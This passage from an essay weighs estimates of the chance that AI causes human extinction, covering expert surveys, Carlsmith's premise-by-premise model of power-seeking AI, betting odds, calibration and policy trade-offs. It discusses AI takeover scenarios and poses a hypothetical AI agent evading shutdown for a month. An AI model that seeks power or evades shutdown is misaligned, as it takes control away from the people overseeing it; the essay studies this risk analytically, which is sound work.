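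The wording of the question matters too. Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that asking researchers to put a probability on extinction encourages them to take the idea seriously. The survey's organisers respond in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that they give people one of three versions of the question at random, and that every version produced a median of 5% or 10% in 2023. Comparing the versions is a good way to test whether their differences affect the answers, but it can't reveal a bias that all three share.

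Other answers from the same series suggest that researchers don't have precise probabilities in mind. In the 2024 survey, they gave even odds that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but didn't give even odds that every *occupation* could be automated until 2098. In 2022, the median probability was 5% for extinction caused by AI and 10% for extinction caused by humans failing to control AI. The second event is part of the first, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, which may explain some of the gap, but the inconsistency is still a reason to be cautious about treating the difference between 5% and 10% as meaningful.

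### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith's estimate is more useful than most because he showed how he reached it. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, he estimated the probability that power-seeking AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He considered systems that can make plans, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, hacking or persuasion. He divided the argument into premises and gave each a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true.

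| Premise | Probability | All premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People become able to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some misaligned systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
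| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The many-steps argument applies mainly to premise 5, in which the AI has to defeat humanity. If a reader halved the probability of premise 5 because of the argument, the total would fall to about 2.6%. The total would fall to the sceptic's 0.1% only if the probability of premise 5 fell from 40% to 0.8%. The argument that a cautious AI would wait also applies to premise 4, but not very strongly, since an AI built in 2040 could wait 25 years and still meet the deadline.

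None of Carlsmith's premises requires anyone to die. Greenblatt guessed that there was a 25% chance of extinction after a takeover, allowing 300 years for it to happen. Multiplying this by the probability of Carlsmith's first five premises gives about a 1.4% chance of takeover followed by extinction.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Treating the first two premises as certain gives a similar figure, 9.9%. That assumption looks more reasonable now than it did in 2021, since AI companies are openly trying to build such systems.

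Some readers accused Carlsmith of the multiple-stage fallacy, because AI could take over even if one of his premises were false. He replied that the scenarios of this kind he could think of made up no more than about half of the risk, so including them would at most double his total. He also said the numbers were tentative and gave a range from 0.1% to 40%. The top of that range is 400 times the bottom, so the 5% is better read as the middle of a wide range than as a measurement.

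### The claim about weeks, factor by factor

The next table applies Carlsmith's method to the claim that the first AGI will kill everyone within weeks of its creation. A worried person and a sceptical person each give a probability to every part of the claim, assuming that the earlier parts are true. All the numbers are invented.

| Part of the claim | Worried | Total so far | Sceptical | Total so far |
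|---|---|---|---|---|
| People build AGI by 2050 | 95% | 95% | 70% | 70% |
| It is misaligned | 70% | 67% | 30% | 21% |
| It tries to take over | 80% | 53% | 40% | 8% |
| It succeeds | 70% | 37% | 20% | 1.7% |
| Everyone dies | 50% | 19% | 20% | 0.3% |
| All of this takes only weeks | 10% | 1.9% | 1% | 0.003% |

The last two factors, how many people would die and how fast, cut the worried person's total from 37% to 1.9%. She can therefore reject the claim about weeks and still put the chance of an AI takeover at 37%. The same factors divide the sceptical person's total by 500, but he thought a takeover improbable even before applying them.

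The last factor also depends on when we start counting the weeks. If we start at the first open act of violence rather than the AGI's creation, the worried person might raise that factor from 10% to 60%, which would bring her total to about 11%. That is close to Hubinger's figure, although his has an earlier deadline and isn't limited to extinction within weeks.

### Bets, models and gut feelings

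A probability can describe a bet that someone would accept. A person who thinks an event 10% likely should be willing to pay up to $10 for a ticket worth $100 if it happens. Extinction spoils this, because nobody could collect the winnings, but the two sides can get around the problem by paying the pessimist first. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030. If *p* is the chance that it does, he breaks even when

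100 = (1 − p) × 200, and therefore p = 50%

This ignores the value of having the money for 13 years. If Yudkowsky could otherwise have borrowed it at 2% above inflation, he would break even if the probability of doom by 2030 were about 35%. So the bet is at most evidence that he thought doom by then was fairly likely, and people also make small bets for fun or to make a point.

Carlsmith reached his 5% by multiplying the probabilities he assigned to a series of premises, so readers can change any they disagree with and see how the total changes. The result still rests on his judgement rather than on data.

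Many other people who give figures are reporting a feeling. Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", and that people are only giving their "gut feeling", as Axios reported. LeCun also calls any estimate a wild guess, although he is confident that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. An experienced scientist's feeling may still be informative, but it would be odd to multiply Hinton's 10% by other numbers or to worry about whether it was really 9% or 11%.

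### Checking a forecast that can come true only once

A forecaster is *calibrated* if things she calls 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. A weather forecaster can check this over hundreds of days, but someone who forecasts human extinction has only one case, and nobody would be alive to check the forecast if extinction happened.

Surviving for a while tells us surprisingly little. Suppose you can't decide between a forecaster who gives extinction a 10% chance this decade and one who gives it 0.1%, so you give each a 50% chance of being right. If the decade passes and people are still here, the chance that the first forecaster was right becomes

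0.9 / (0.9 + 0.999) ≈ 47%

Ten years of survival would barely change your mind.

We can learn more by asking forecasters about events that would happen earlier. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three highly skilled forecasters to find questions whose answers would change their views on AI risk. They produced 75 questions and estimated how much each answer would reveal about the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100.

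Such questions can also expose inconsistent beliefs. Imagine a forecaster who puts extinction at 5%. She says that she would raise this to 15% if an AI agent evaded shutdown for a month before 2028, and lower it to 4% otherwise. Her present figure has to be the average of the two, so she must give the escape about a 9% chance:

0.09 × 15% + 0.91 × 4% ≈ 5%

If she privately thinks an escape is 40% likely, one of her numbers must be wrong. If several events she called unlikely happen, other people have reason to distrust her estimate of extinction too. A good record on early questions would not prove that she was right about extinction, because she might understand AI agents well but know little about how a conflict with them would end.

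### When the argument itself may be wrong

The sceptical person's 0.003% raises another difficulty. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explained it in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), using the example of particle colliders. Physicists had argued that the chance of a collider destroying the Earth was extremely small. But an argument can contain a mistake, and the chance of a mistake may be far larger than the probability that the argument produces. If A means that the argument is sound,

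P(disaster) = P(A) × P(disaster given A) + P(not A) × P(disaster given not A)

Suppose that the sceptic of 2022 has an argument that puts the chance of doom at 0.1%. You think there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, and that if it is, the chance of doom is 5%. The total is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.09% + 0.5% = 0.59%

The total is nearly six times the sceptic's figure, and most of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. The 0.003% estimate is even more sensitive to this possibility. A 1% chance that its reasoning is flawed, with a 1% chance of disaster in that case, would add 0.01%, about three times the original estimate.

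A probability can still be small even if the argument for it is wrong. If the physicists made a mistake in their calculation, the collider is probably still safe, because most machines don't destroy the Earth. For AI, people disagree about how likely extinction is if the argument for a low probability is wrong, so the formula can show that 0.003% is overconfident but not what the right number is.

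Very high estimates have the same weakness, as Englander told Yudkowsky. If there is a 10% chance that Yampolskiy's argument is flawed, and a 50% chance of doom if it is flawed, his 99.99% estimate of doom falls to about 95%, which makes survival 500 times more likely.

### From "improbable" to "safe to ignore"

Quick extinction can be worth worrying about even if it is improbable, because how much a risk matters also depends on how many people it would kill. A 0.1% chance of killing 8.3 billion people amounts to 8.3 million deaths on average. Even the sceptical person's 0.003% amounts to about 250,000.

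One commenter on *Why I don’t believe in doom* made this point to the sceptic, calling even a 0.001% chance of doom relatively high. The commenter compared it to preparing for pandemics and proposed spending a millionth of world economic output, about $80 million, on reducing it, but admitted that the figures were arbitrary. A 0.001% risk amounts to 83,000 deaths on average. If the $80 million removed a hundredth of that risk, it would prevent 830 deaths at a cost of about $96,000 each. American government agencies value preventing a single death at more than $10 million, so the spending would be well worthwhile by their standard. The calculation assumes that somebody knows how to remove a hundredth of the risk, which may be harder than finding the money.

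An estimate may also be low because the forecaster expects people to take precautions. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some of its forecasters expected earlier disasters to lead to protective laws, and so doubted that AI would kill a tenth of humanity. If a government read their low estimates and decided not to pass any laws, it would remove the reason the estimates were low.

### From "cannot be ruled out" to "must come first"

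Being unable to rule out extinction does not mean that preventing it must take priority over everything else. In the 2022 post, the imaginary opponent suggests planning for the worst case. The sceptic answers with an example from computer security to show that an unrealistic idea of the danger leads to costly precautions. If you believe that a hacker might break into your house and eat your dog as well as steal your password, you will build a wall seven metres high and hire a bodyguard.

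Precautions do have costs, and the wrong ones don't help, as with the wall in the story, which does nothing to protect the password. But the story has little bearing on the commenter's proposal, because $80 million shared by the whole world is a far smaller burden than a seven-metre wall. The sceptic also says in the same post that it is great that people are working on the problem, so the two may disagree mainly about the size of the budget.

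A deeper problem with "cannot be ruled out" is that it applies to almost everything. We cannot rule out that an advanced AI will kill everyone, or that humanity will die in a future pandemic that only an advanced AI could have stopped. If the mere possibility of extinction were enough to decide policy, we would have to both stop AI and hurry to build it. To choose, we need at least a rough idea of which danger is more likely.

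After his team's study at RAND, Vermeer also asked, in Scientific American, whether the possibility of extinction means that we should shut AI down to be safe, and he answered no. He argued that a shutdown makes sense only if people don't care much about the benefits of AI, and that they care a great deal. He would rather reduce the number of nuclear weapons, restrict the gases that heat the planet most, monitor pandemics better and invest in AI safety research, all of which would be useful even if no AI ever attacked anyone.

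Vermeer is right that the mere possibility of extinction doesn't justify a shutdown, but he goes too far in saying that only people who care little about AI's benefits could want one. A healthy patient who wants an operation will accept a general anaesthetic with about a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing her, but would probably refuse it if the chance were 1 in 10. People could also delay AI without giving it up for ever. Whether a pause is reasonable therefore depends on how likely the disaster is, how much a pause would reduce the risk, and what would be lost by pausing. RAND's study did not estimate how likely the disaster was, so it can't settle the question. Vermeer also doubts that numerical forecasts of extinction are much use to policymakers, but without even a rough estimate it is hard to say that the benefits outweigh the risk.

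People who give the same estimate can still disagree about what to do. The AI researchers whose median estimate was 10% were also asked which pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. Portfolio reports that 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. They agreed much more about research, with 72% wanting more work on AI safety.
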